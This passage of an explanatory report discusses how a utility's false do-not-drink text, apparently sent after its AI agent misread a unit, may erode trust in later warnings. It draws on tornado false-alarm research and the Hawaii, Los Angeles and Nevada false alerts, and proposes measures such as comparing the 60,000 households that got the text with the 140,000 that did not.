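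People's estimates differ from the official rate for several reasons. Trainor's team found that people define a false alarm in different ways. Forecasters count a warning as correct if a tornado touches down anywhere in the warned area, while a resident may expect to see it, or may count a bad storm as close enough. If one warning in four were correct and each tornado crossed 1% of the warned area, a tornado would reach a given resident in one warning out of 400. Yet Lim's team found that residents thought warnings were more accurate than they are, so people evidently don't judge them only by what happens on their own street. News coverage, trust in the forecaster and vivid memories of real tornadoes must matter too. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found that people's impressions only partly reflect real experience, but that people who thought warnings were inaccurate trusted the weather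 service less and said they were less likely to respond.

An experiment suggests that small changes in the false alarm rate have little effect on whether people follow warnings. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people decide night after night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice that was sometimes a false alarm. People followed the advice more when they were told the probability of frost, but not when there were slightly fewer false alarms. The utility could apply this by stating the grounds for its next genuine warning: "Two separate laboratories have confirmed this result."

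The tornado research only partly fits an AI agent's mistake. A forecaster who warns of a tornado that doesn't form has made a reasonable judgment, whereas the utility misread a unit, and people may forgive the forecaster more easily. Tornado warnings are also frequent enough that one more false alarm makes little difference to the false-alarm rate. The utility may never have sent a do-not-drink text before, in which case every such warning it has sent was false.

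There is little data on how these false alerts affected people's trust in later ones. For Hawaii, there are only tweets, which have not been counted, from people who doubted the next alert. When a tsunami warning reached the islands in July 2025, so many people drove away from the coast that traffic jammed, so at least some people still acted on warnings after the false missile alert. In Los Angeles, the county's emergency director pleaded with residents not to turn off alerts on their phones, but there appears to be no public count of how many did. The false earthquake alert in Nevada was only a year ago, and no published study seems to have followed up the people who received it.

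Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the false text lowers the share of households that obey the next real water warning from 80% to 76%. In a city of 200,000 households, 8,000 more would keep drinking the contaminated water. If the contaminant made one in 100 of those households ill, at a cost of $500 each, the extra harm would be $40,000, far less than the $120,000 that people spent on bottled water. If it killed one person per 10,000 of those households, the drop in trust would cause an expected 0.8 deaths. An operator that sends life-saving warnings should therefore worry about trust far more than one that sends delivery notices.

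### What to measure afterwards

The operator stopped the send at 14:03, after about 60,000 households had received the false text but before it reached the other 140,000. This gives the utility an unusual chance to measure the damage to trust. If the software worked through the list in random order, the two groups differ only by chance, and any later gap in trust probably comes from the error. The comparison is weaker if the software went by district or surname. The utility could phone 400 households from each group and ask what they would do if a do-not-drink text arrived that afternoon. If 80% of the unaffected group said they would obey, a survey of that size would reliably detect a drop of about eight percentage points. The survey would understate the damage if many of the 140,000 had heard about the error on the news.

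The questions should cover behaviour as well as opinion, since a customer can be angry with the utility and still obey its next warning. Repeating the survey after six months would show whether any drop lasts. The utility should also track these figures:

- Opt-outs, meaning the number of households that have blocked its texts since the error, compared with an ordinary month.
- The response to the next true warning, from a quick phone survey of both groups on the day.
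- The share of buyers who got their money back, and how long serious claims took to settle.
- The time from discovering the error to telling customers, the regulator and the county.

The households that opted out deserve attention first. If 1,200 of the 60,000 households blocked the utility's texts, a real warning by text cannot reach them. The utility can write to them, explain what has changed and ask whether they would accept safety warnings without the repair notices.
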